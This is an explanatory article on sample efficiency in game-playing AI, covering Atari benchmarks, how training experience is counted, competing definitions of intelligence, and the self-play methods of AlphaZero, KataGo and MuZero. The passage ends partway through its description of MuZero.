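# Sample efficiency in game-playing AI as evidence of progress toward general intelligence

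## How game-playing agents learn and how their training data are counted

Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learning system needs to reach a given skill level. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied it mostly with games, because games have scores and computers can easily run them millions of times. The programs that made game-playing AI famous in the 2010s learned from weeks' or years' worth of play. Some later programs reach a person's typical score on a set of Atari video games after about two hours of play. Some researchers see this drop as a sign of progress toward general intelligence, the ability to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as experience, and experience is easy to miscount.

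### Agent, environment and reward

The programs discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal of success. In Pong, for example, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, the player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen and the console controls the paddle on the other. Each side scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the game ends when one side has 21. The program that controls the player's paddle is the *agent*, and everything else, including the opposing paddle, is the *environment*.

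*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the emulator interface used in most work on Atari games. The agent receives an *observation*, a screen image 160 pixels wide and 210 high. It responds with an *action*, one of 18 combinations of joystick position and button. The interface then returns a new image and a *reward*, typically the change in the score. In Pong, the reward is 0 most of the time, +1 when the agent wins a point and −1 when it loses one. An *episode* is one game, from reset to finish.

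A single image does not show which way the ball is travelling, so agents usually work from a *state* that combines several observations. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, stack four consecutive frames, for instance. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. A good policy does not chase the next reward. It maximizes the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

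G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps later counts about 0.37 times as much as a point won at once. Researchers then grade the agent on its undiscounted score. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note this mismatch and explain that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum. They also warn that a high score does not necessarily show progress in AI, because in some games an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a person would consider the point of the game.

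Rewards in Pong are rare, so an agent needs to estimate how a rally is going before it ends. A *value function* provides this estimate. The state-value function gives the expected return from a state under a particular policy. The action-value function, written Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the ball is approaching low and the paddle is high, a well-trained Q is larger for "down" than for "up".

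Many agents learn Q by correcting one guess with a slightly later guess. After each step the agent compares its estimate Q(s, a) with

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. It then moves the old estimate toward this target. Early in training, only the states just before a point carry any information. The ball slips past the opponent, the +1 raises the estimate for the state before it, and on a later rally that higher estimate raises the one before that. Credit creeps back, rally by rally, to the stroke that won the point. This is one reason why simple methods need so much play. The agent also takes a random action now and then, so as to try moves that it currently rates poorly.

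### Learning with and without a model

In this field, a *model* is a function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. A model of Pong would predict where the ball and paddles will be if the agent pushes the joystick up. *Model-based* agents use a model to plan ahead or to generate training data, and *model-free* agents don't use one. A programmer can give an agent a perfect model of chess or Go by coding the rules, but an agent generally has to learn a model of an Atari game from play.

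The online primer *EfficientZero* explains that an agent with accurate action-values can play well without a model by choosing the action with the largest value. An agent with only accurate state-values also needs a model to work out which state each action would lead to.

The distinction between model-free and model-based agents is less sharp than the names suggest. Most model-free Atari agents use *experience replay*: they store past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and train on them again. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) point out that replay shares the main advantage of a model, since it lets an agent improve through extra computation without new data. They call any such improvement planning. In a deterministic game, a stored transition is as good as a perfect model's prediction for the same state and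 action. But replay cannot supply transitions that never happened. If the paddle moved up and missed the ball, the agent can train on that miss many times, but only a learned model can predict what would have happened if the paddle had moved down, and that prediction may be wrong.

### Sample efficiency

A *sample* is one real interaction with the environment: the agent acts, and the game returns an observation and a reward. Replayed transitions are not new samples, and neither are *imagined* ones, which a learned model generates. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, gives the definition that fits this usage:

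sample efficiency = 1/S,

where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task.

Two agents' sample efficiency can be compared by fixing a score and counting the samples each needs to reach it, or by fixing the number of samples and comparing scores. Dorner argues for fixing the score because the difficulty of gaining another point varies between games and between levels of play, while a given ratio of sample counts means the same thing in all of them. If agent A first matches the console's built-in opponent at Pong after 10 million samples and agent B does so after 5 million, B is twice as sample-efficient. If both agents instead stop at the same number of samples, and A averages a score of 5 and B averages 10, B is not twice as good in any useful sense. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and climbing from 5 to 10 may be much easier or harder than climbing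 from 10 to 15.

A real comparison shows how far apart the two readings can be. Kaiser and colleagues built SimPLe, a model-based agent that learned each of 26 Atari games from 102,400 steps. van Hasselt and colleagues retuned Rainbow, a model-free agent with replay, for the same conditions. At 100,000 steps its median score was roughly 25% higher than SimPLe's. But it had already matched SimPLe at about 70,000 steps, which makes it nearly 1.5 times as sample-efficient at that score. (Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe, and by their count each agent then won 13 of the 26 games.)

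Under this definition, an agent that never reaches the target score has no S, and the ranking of two agents can change with the target. Kaiser and colleagues found that SimPLe's lead over PPO, a standard model-free method, had disappeared by 500,000 steps. So a claim that one agent is more sample-efficient than another is incomplete without the task and the target score. Partly for convenience, the most common test, Atari 100k, instead fixes the number of steps at 100,000 per game and reports the scores, and readers infer efficiency from them.

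### Steps, frames and hours

The Atari emulator produces 60 frames per second of game time, but agents seldom decide that often. In the usual setting the agent chooses an action and the emulator repeats it for four frames. One *step*, meaning one decision, therefore lasts four frames, or about a fifteenth of a second. The conversions follow:

- 100,000 steps × 4 = 400,000 frames; 400,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 6,667 seconds, or about 1.85 hours.
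- 200 million frames ÷ 60 ≈ 3.33 million seconds, or about 38.6 days of non-stop play. This is 50 million steps.

The standard budget for Atari agents was for years 200 million frames, 500 times that of Atari 100k. Confusing frames with steps when comparing papers gives an error of a factor of four if agents repeat each action for four frames. The repeat length can vary. Bellemare and colleagues had their agents act every five frames, so 100,000 steps would last 2.3 hours. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend including skipped frames when reporting training data. They advise against counting episodes because better players survive longer in many games, so two agents with equal numbers of episodes may have had very different amounts of practice, with the faster learner getting more.

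The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so the same moves always produce the same game, and an agent could score well at Pong by memorizing a sequence of moves without responding to the ball. Many researchers now add a little randomness to make this harder. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark that uses the Sonic games, delays each new action by one frame with probability 0.25.

### Samples, replay, computation and time

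"Two hours of play" describes the game's clock. It leaves open how often the agent trained on what it had seen, how much computation that took and how long the researchers waited. The figures that van Hasselt and colleagues give for Rainbow and SimPLe separate real from recycled experience:

| Agent | Real steps per game | Replayed or imagined transitions | Transitions per real step |
|---|---|---|---|
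| Rainbow, original settings | 50 million | 400 million replayed | 8 |
| Rainbow, retuned for little data | 100,000 | 3.2 million replayed | 32 |
| SimPLe | 102,400 | 15.2 million imagined | about 148 |

Both low-data agents used about two hours of Pong, but SimPLe trained on nearly five times as many transitions as the retuned Rainbow. Each of SimPLe's transitions also required more computation, because a neural network had to generate it, while Rainbow fetched its transitions from memory.

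More training per sample is in fact one of the standard ways to need fewer samples. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the exchange rate on simulated control tasks, not on Atari games. Let σ be the number of training updates per sample. They found that the data an agent needs for a fixed performance follow

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α,

with constants β and α that depend on the task and the target. As σ rises, the need for data falls toward a floor, D_min, below which no amount of retraining helps. The bill for computation goes up meanwhile. In the simplified form that Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, use, computation is proportional to σ × N × D, where N is the size of the network. If doubling σ cut the data by a fifth, computation would rise by 60%. An agent that halves the samples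 may thus embody a better idea about learning, or the same idea with a larger computing budget, and the sample count alone cannot tell a reader which.

More computation does not always raise an agent's score when the amount of training data is fixed. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) compares BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a model-free agent from 2023, with two larger variants, all trained on 100,000 steps per game. The variant with a much wider network scored worse than plain BBF despite using about 14 times the GPU-hours, while an ensemble of five BBF-sized networks scored modestly better than plain BBF with about 8 times the GPU-hours.

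Wall-clock time also varies separately. Fu and colleagues observe that extra updates per sample must run one after another, which lengthens training, whereas a larger network mostly adds work that chips can do in parallel. Parallel hardware can also process enormous amounts of play quickly. By Dorner's figures, DQN, the 2015 DeepMind agent that brought deep learning to Atari, took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system, trained on 100 times as many frames in 12 hours, a nineteenth of the time. Those 20 billion frames amount to about ten and a half years of play at normal speed.

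### The human-normalized score

A point in Pong and a point in another game are not the same thing, so researchers rescale scores before they compare games. The usual scale puts random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

Feigenbaum and colleagues list the raw numbers. In Pong random play averages −20.4, the human 15.0 and BBF 13.4, which gives 33.8 / 35.4, or about 95%. In Alien, another of the 26 games, random play averages 184.8, the human 7,128.0 and BBF 1,092.4:

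(1,092.4 − 184.8) / (7,128.0 − 184.8) = 907.6 / 6,943.2 ≈ 13%.

With the same number of samples per game, BBF scores almost as well as the human in Pong but far worse in Alien. In Boxing, where the human's score of 12.0 is barely above random play, BBF's 82.7 is about 700% of the human score. A few games like Boxing can dominate a plain average, so researchers tend to report a median or an average over the middle half of the results. To save computation, these runs used fewer updates per sample than BBF's best setting, so they probably understate its performance slightly.

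An agent's score relative to a human depends heavily on which human is used. Bellemare and colleagues cautioned early on that people often play without trying to maximize the score, and that they bring prior knowledge that is hard to build into a general-purpose agent. Their own comparison used a beginner who had never played Atari games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the beginner averaged 156 points against 108 for random play, while the reference human in Feigenbaum and colleagues' table scored 42,055. BBF scored 964.8. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%, that is about 2% using the stronger player and nearly 1,800% using the beginner. The comparison is rough because the two tables follow somewhat different protocols.

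## Why learning from less data is taken as a sign of intelligence

An agent that matches a person at Pong after two hours of play has learned Pong quickly. Treating that as a sign of intelligence requires a further argument, and researchers use three. The first makes efficient learning part of the definition of intelligence. The second treats the need for huge amounts of data as an obstacle between deep learning and general intelligence. The third is that experience is hard to gather in the real world. People often conflate these arguments, but an objection that defeats one can fail to apply to the others.

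### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

The definitional argument comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). AI researchers usually compared programs with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. Chollet objected that skill depends heavily on what a system already knows and how much it has practised. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI tests built on his ideas, says that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. The argument then goes as follows:

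1. Skill that developers have bought in this way is not a sign of intelligence in the system.
2. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, once we allow for its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the task departs from its training.
3. Other things being equal, an agent that reaches a given score with fewer samples acquires skill more efficiently.
4. So that agent is more intelligent, at least over the tasks in question.

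ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

Psychologists have long linked intelligence to learning. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) quote several of their definitions, including "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and "the capacity to acquire capacity". They also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but knows little, so the answer depends on how much time we allow for learning. Someone who solves a hard problem at once may have seen it before, and someone who solves it eventually may have tried every possible answer. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

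Chollet's formula, in outline and without his weights for the value of each skill, is

intelligence over a set of tasks = average over the tasks of [GD / (P + E)].

All three quantities refer to reaching a fixed level of skill at a task:

- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system has before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information, new to the system, that training offers it.
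- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that a learner could not get just by doing as well as possible on the training situations.

A system therefore scores high when it handles unfamiliar situations after little preparation.

The sample count S is not a term in Chollet's formula, which uses priors, experience (E) and generalization difficulty (GD). A thousand nearly identical screens add a thousand to S but almost nothing to E. An agent trained and tested on the same Atari game may also face a low GD, in which case its score is low however fast it learns. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a solution. No general procedure can compute that length, so nobody can calculate a real agent's exact score. Researchers can count samples, and they often use S in place of the whole formula.

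### Two learners with the same sample count

In a hypothetical game, the player collects keys to open doors. Two learners, A and B, both reach the average human score after 100,000 steps, so they are equally sample-efficient. But A's programmers gave it a detector for keys and doors and the rule that keys open doors, which together make up 80% of the solution, while B started with no built-in knowledge of the game.

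Suppose that 100,000 steps offer each learner just enough relevant information to learn the whole solution. B took in all of it. A lacked only a fifth of the solution but needed just as much play to learn it, because it missed most of the information available. The table also includes an improved version of A that needs half the play.

| Learner | Samples (S) | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | GD / (P + E) |
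|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.56 × GD |
| A, improved | 50,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 × GD |
| B | 100,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 × GD |

A and B tie on S alone, but B scores 1.8 times as high as A by Chollet's formula. The improved A is twice as sample-efficient as B and still scores lower. The numbers are invented, but the reversal can happen whenever two learners start with different amounts of relevant knowledge. Inferring more efficient learning from fewer samples therefore requires other things to be equal, and they seldom are in comparisons between real agents.

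It also matters when the counting starts. If A had learned its 80% by playing other games, a fuller count would include that play. A person playing an Atari game for the first time is more like A than B, and researchers have run experiments to find out how much such players already know.

The improved A is still a better choice than B for somebody who needs a program to play the key game tomorrow.

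Another objection is to the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. This weaker claim still supports treating fast learning as evidence of intelligence, but it does not justify ranking two systems by learning speed alone, because a slower learner might show its intelligence in some other way.

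### Universal intelligence: counting reward

Legg and Hutter's own formal definition gives learning speed no separate term. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, does badly on this measure because it collects a great deal of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple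 learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Learning speed still affects the score because an agent misses reward while it learns. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and collects about 90 in its first 100 cycles. The other explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2, then earns 1.0 per cycle, for a total of 36 over the same period. The explorer catches up after 640 cycles and stays ahead, so the agents rank differently over 100 cycles than over 1,000.

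Legg and Hutter's formula lets each environment set its own time scale for rewards. In one of their examples, an agent earns 2^(−k) in cycle k if it alternates between two actions. About 99.9% of the total reward is available in the first ten cycles, so an agent that takes longer to find the pattern gains almost nothing from it. Other environments give more of their reward later, so slow learners lose less. Legg and Hutter say explicitly that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data.

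The sharper disagreement with Chollet is over prior knowledge. Universal intelligence counts reward in full, whether the agent learned how to earn it or its programmers built the knowledge in. In the key game, A would probably outscore B on this measure because its head start would bring in reward early. Chollet's formula would lower A's score for the same head start. The underlying dispute is whether intelligence is what a system can do or how little help it needed to get there.

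Legg and Hutter argue that efficient use of resources is not part of intelligence. They write that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving ability would not strike us as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But they are talking about computation, and a supporter of Chollet can reply that training data are a different kind of resource because, unlike a large brain, they can contain the answers.

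Universal intelligence has its own weaknesses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify giving simple environments more weight. K is also incomputable, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

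*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) tries to make the idea practical by testing agents on a large sample of games within a time limit. If the score rewarded improvement, an agent could cheat by playing badly on purpose at first and then playing normally. Averaging over all attempts would penalize an agent for exploring. The paper therefore proposes a learning phase that does not count, followed by a test phase, with the agent choosing when to make the irreversible switch. If Legg and Hutter's two agents had 100 cycles under this scheme, the explorer could switch after 80 and win by 1.0 to 0.9. If every cycle counted toward a simple total, it would lose by 36 to 90. How much fast learning counts therefore depends on the scoring rule.

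Schaul and colleagues also warn against dividing performance by the resources an agent uses, because an agent that acts at random and extremely fast could get a high ratio from a tiny reward. Both Chollet's formula and the definition of sample efficiency as 1/S avoid this problem by first requiring the agent to reach a fixed level of skill, which a random agent will rarely do.

### One definition among several

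How far sample efficiency counts as progress toward AGI depends on the definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement. Some measure performance on tasks, and some measure how much human labour is replaced. Others place systems on a scale of capabilities or compare them with a psychological profile of a well-educated adult. Chollet's definition is among those that measure how efficiently a system acquires skill.

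Aguilera Briones then used these families to test the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance family supported the claim; the skill-acquisition family did not. A single author did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and AI systems have since done far better on the ARC-AGI tests. The exercise still shows that these definitions measure different things, so progress under one may not be progress under another.

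Critics also argue that tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Researchers apply the definition mainly through the ARC-AGI tests, which for years consisted of small visual puzzles. A system might do well on those puzzles and little else, or fail them and still learn quickly in other areas.

The reply is that this objection confuses a definition with a test of it. Chollet's formula averages over a set of tasks, which need not be visual puzzles. Legg and Hutter defend their own definition similarly, by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and they keep that definition even though any actual test can check for only some regularities. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 edition of the benchmark, also broadens the format by replacing the puzzles with unfamiliar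 games.

This seems a good defence of the definition, but it gives less support to any particular score, which covers only the tasks in the test. Someone who treats a high score on ARC-AGI or Atari games as evidence of general intelligence still has to show that systems that learn quickly there also learn quickly elsewhere.

### The data obstacle

The obstacle argument does not need a definition of intelligence. It starts from a doubt that critics of deep learning often raised:

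1. A generally intelligent system must be able to learn many tasks for which little experience is available.
2. Deep reinforcement learning needed enormous amounts of experience for a single game.
3. Unless that need fell, the approach was unlikely to lead to general intelligence.
4. The need has fallen sharply on some games.
5. So this reason for doubt is now weaker.

Dorner calculates that the largest Atari projects had reached 90 billion frames per game by 2020, which is 47.6 years of play. No one could give a robot or a medical system that much practice at each new task.

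How researchers cut the need for data makes little difference to this argument. Dorner points out that two of the low-data records from 2019 came essentially from retuning the 2017 agent Rainbow, and he takes them as a sign of renewed interest in small data budgets more than of new ideas about learning. That is disappointing as evidence of conceptual progress, but it suggests to anyone who doubted that deep learning could manage with less data that it had needed so much partly because researchers had not been tuning their agents for small budgets.

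Built-in knowledge is more of a problem. If programmers lower S by giving an agent the rules of each new task, they have replaced the data with human labour. The agent still could not take up a task that nobody had prepared it for, which was the original worry.

Sample efficiency may also fail to carry over to other tasks. In the usual Atari 100k setting, an agent learns each of the 26 games separately and from scratch, for a total of 2.6 million steps, or about 48 hours of play. Nothing learned in Pong helps with Alien. An agent that learned something general while playing the games one after another should need fewer samples for the last game than for the first, but scores from 26 separately trained agents cannot show this. Legg and Hutter make a similar point when they argue that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless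 until its engineers reworked it.

Schaul and colleagues recall that researchers once expected serious progress in chess to produce insights and techniques for real-world problems, and that it did not. Atari agents that learn from two hours of play have a better claim to generality than Deep Blue had, because the same learning method works on many games with little or no change. But their need for less data answers only one objection, and is no reason to stop doubting that they can transfer what they learn or cope without a score to guide them.

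### Where experience is expensive

The practical argument is the easiest to defend, partly because it is the most modest. In some kinds of work, collecting each sample takes time or money, or risks breaking something. People can't use a method that needs more samples than they can reasonably collect, so a more efficient method can be used in more places.

Dorner makes this case for robotics and other physical work, where machines that learn by trial and error are often slow, fragile or costly to run. He cites Tucker and colleagues (2020), who single out robotics as a field where better sample efficiency would probably open up new applications to many users. A robot arm that makes one decision per second needs about 28 hours for 100,000 steps, and would need 19 months without a break for the older Atari budget of 50 million. The same problem hardly exists in simulation. Dorner cites a system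 that could process a billion frames of a simulated 3D world for about $25.

The argument has limits, because a system that learns slowly can still be very useful if it can learn in a cheap simulator. Training may take the equivalent of decades of practice, but developers only have to do it once and can then copy the result to any number of machines. Dorner accepts that more accurate simulators, or better transfer between tasks, could bring reinforcement learning into the real world without any gain in sample efficiency, but he adds that real processes are often prohibitively hard to simulate.

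The conclusion is strictly about usefulness, not intelligence. The two are most closely related when a machine has to learn something its makers could not have known in advance. A household robot can learn to grip a cup in a simulator, but it has to learn the layout of its owner's kitchen in that kitchen, from only as many samples as the owner will tolerate.

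## Self-play with given rules and with learned rules: AlphaZero and MuZero

A Go program can play millions of games against itself using only computer time, whereas a household robot gets few chances to practise in its owner's kitchen. DeepMind used self-play in a series of programs that relied less and less on human knowledge. AlphaGo started from human games, AlphaZero needed only the rules, and MuZero learned a model of each game from play. All three needed a lot of data, but MuZero was the basis for EfficientZero, an agent that learns Atari games from two hours of play.

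Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, far too many to search exhaustively. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions played by human experts and combined this with self-play and search. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

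### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, combines one neural network with a search. Given a position s, the network produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its prediction of the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). The network's weights θ start at random, so its first predictions are worthless. Training then repeats five steps:

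1. Before each move, the program looks ahead with a *Monte Carlo tree search*. It runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The coded rules determine what follows from each move, and the network evaluates the new position.
2. The program picks a move at random, in proportion to how many simulations went through each one. It then searches and moves for the other side with the same network, and so on until the game ends. The rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
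3. For every position in the game, the program stores the proportions of simulations, written π, and the result z from the point of view of the player to move.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that p moves toward π and v moves toward z.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

The fourth step minimizes the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's proportions, and the third discourages very large weights.

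The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older Go programs, which judged a position by playing random games from it. AlphaZero uses the network's estimate v instead. To evaluate a move, it averages the estimates for all the positions its search reaches through that move, so individual errors tend to cancel out.

### A search with two moves

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives a simple form of the rule that guides each simulation. At every position in the tree, the simulation follows the move a with the largest

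V(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here V(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, and P(a) is the probability the network gives that move. n(a) is the number of simulations that have gone through a, N is the total number for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. V(a) favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high network probability but few simulations, and it shrinks as n(a) grows.

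Suppose there are two legal moves. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, but A leads to positions worth 0.3 and B to positions worth 0.7, on a scale where 1 is a certain win. To keep the arithmetic short, let c = 1 and let every visit to a move return the same value. In a real search, the averages change as the tree deepens. After one simulation through each move, the search continues as follows:

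| Simulation | Visits so far (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0.795 | 0.912 | B |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 0.906 | 0.873 | A |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 0.767 | 0.900 | B |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 0.822 | 0.868 | B |
| 7 | 2, 4 | 0.872 | 0.847 | A |
| 8 | 3, 4 | 0.763 | 0.859 | B |
| 9 | 3, 5 | 0.795 | 0.841 | B |
| 10 | 3, 6 | 0.825 | 0.829 | B |

The final counts are 3 for A and 7 for B, so the policy target π is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. The search has reversed the network's original probabilities, which were 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If training makes the network match the target exactly, the policy term of the loss falls from 0.95 to 0.61. The next time this position arises, the search starts with a higher probability for B and can use more of its simulations to examine the replies to B. With 800 simulations and the same values, about 94% would go through B.

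Programmers can also control how strictly the program follows the counts by raising each count to the power 1/τ, where τ is called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. When τ is 1, the program plays B 70% of the time. When τ is 0.5, it plays B about 84% of the time, since 49/(9 + 49) ≈ 0.84. Higher temperatures make games more varied but play weaker.

### Why the opponent keeps improving

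In its first games AlphaZero plays both sides almost at random, and one side wins by luck. Some positions still lead to wins more often than others, and the network begins to learn which ones. Its better estimates of positions improve the search, which gives the network better moves to imitate, and the improved network then strengthens the next search. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) traces the idea to earlier work in which a tree search served as the expert and a neural network as its fast learner.

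The opponent is the same network, so it improves at the same rate and the results stay informative. If two players each win half their games, each result carries one bit of information. If a beginner wins one game in a hundred against a champion, a result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, and almost every position in the training data is labeled a loss. Self-play therefore works as a curriculum that gets harder as the learner improves, and it needs no human examples because the search supplies the moves to imitate and the rules determine who won.

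Self-play might produce a network worse than the last one, so AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network. The program might also keep repeating moves it already rates highly, so AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, which makes it try moves it would otherwise ignore.

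Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most common human chess openings during training and played them frequently. This is good evidence that self-play can rediscover what people worked out over centuries. But AlphaZero started with a perfect simulator of the game, a network laid out to match the board, and settings based on typical game lengths and numbers of legal moves. Chollet would count all of this as prior knowledge.

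### How many games AlphaZero needed

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The runs took only 9, 12 and 34 hours because 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generated the games in parallel. By a generous estimate, a human master might play ten games a day for 40 years, or about 146,000 games, so AlphaZero trained on about 300 times as many games of chess as a master plays in a lifetime.

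Those totals include games that AlphaZero played after it had passed human strength. In Go, it took 8 of its 34 hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. If it played games at a steady rate, it had played about 5 million by then, or 34 human lifetimes of games. This count leaves out what a master learns from teachers and from other people's games. Still, the guess for a human lifetime would have to be more than 30 times too low for a master to need as many games as AlphaZero.

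The count also excludes the 800 simulations AlphaZero runs before each move, because moves it only considers are not samples. Its developers had little reason to reduce the number of samples, though they had good reason to reduce computation.

### KataGo's savings

David Wu built KataGo, an open-source Go program, to reduce the computation this kind of training requires. His main run used at most 28 GPUs (graphics chips) for 19 days, or about 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, used about 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo's strength with roughly one-fiftieth of the computation.

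KataGo still played 4.2 million games, a fifth of AlphaZero's 21 million and about 29 human lifetimes of play. The comparison with AlphaZero is rough, since nobody matched the two programs for strength and KataGo played some of its games on smaller boards. It suggests that KataGo reduced computation much more than it reduced the number of games.

Part of the saving came from learning more from each game. AlphaZero learns only who won, so when it loses because of a mistake in one corner, the result doesn't show which corner. KataGo also predicts who will own each point on the board at the end, so its prediction errors are largest in the corner where it made the mistake. Another part came from running a full search on only a quarter of turns and a quick one on the rest, which lets KataGo play more games with the same computation.

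To measure these effects, Wu removed one improvement at a time and recorded how much longer the program then took to reach the same strength:

| Improvement | Approximate speed-up | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point | 1.65 | Yes |
| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 | No |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 1.55 | Yes |
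| Varying the length of the search | 1.37 | No |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 | No |
| Forcing exploration, then removing its traces from the targets | 1.25 | No |

The four general improvements multiply to a speed-up of about 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones to about 2.6, for a total of roughly 9. Wu thinks this is an underestimate because these test runs lasted only two days and some of the improvements were still becoming more effective. He attributes part of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation. So KataGo's fiftyfold saving combines better general methods, built-in knowledge of Go and better engineering, and only the first would help an agent learn an unrelated task.

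Later developers used the efficiency gains to make KataGo stronger. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its newer networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original run.

Researchers are still looking for ways to make self-play more efficient. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) attributes part of the inefficiency to starting every game from an empty board. It describes an earlier method, Go-Exploit, which starts some games from stored intermediate positions and needed fewer samples than AlphaZero to learn Connect Four and Go on a small board.

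### MuZero's three networks

AlphaZero's search uses the coded rules for three purposes: to work out the next position, to list the legal moves and to recognize the end of the game. No one can easily write such rules for a robot's surroundings, or even for most video games. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, replaces them inside the search with a learned model. It has three connected networks:

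- The representation network h turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, a grid of numbers: s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
- The prediction network f gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

In Pong, h converts the latest screens into s₀. To consider pushing the joystick up, MuZero feeds s₀ and "up" into g, which returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state s₁. Then f estimates how good s₁ is and what to try next. The search otherwise works much as it does in AlphaZero. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per decision in Atari.

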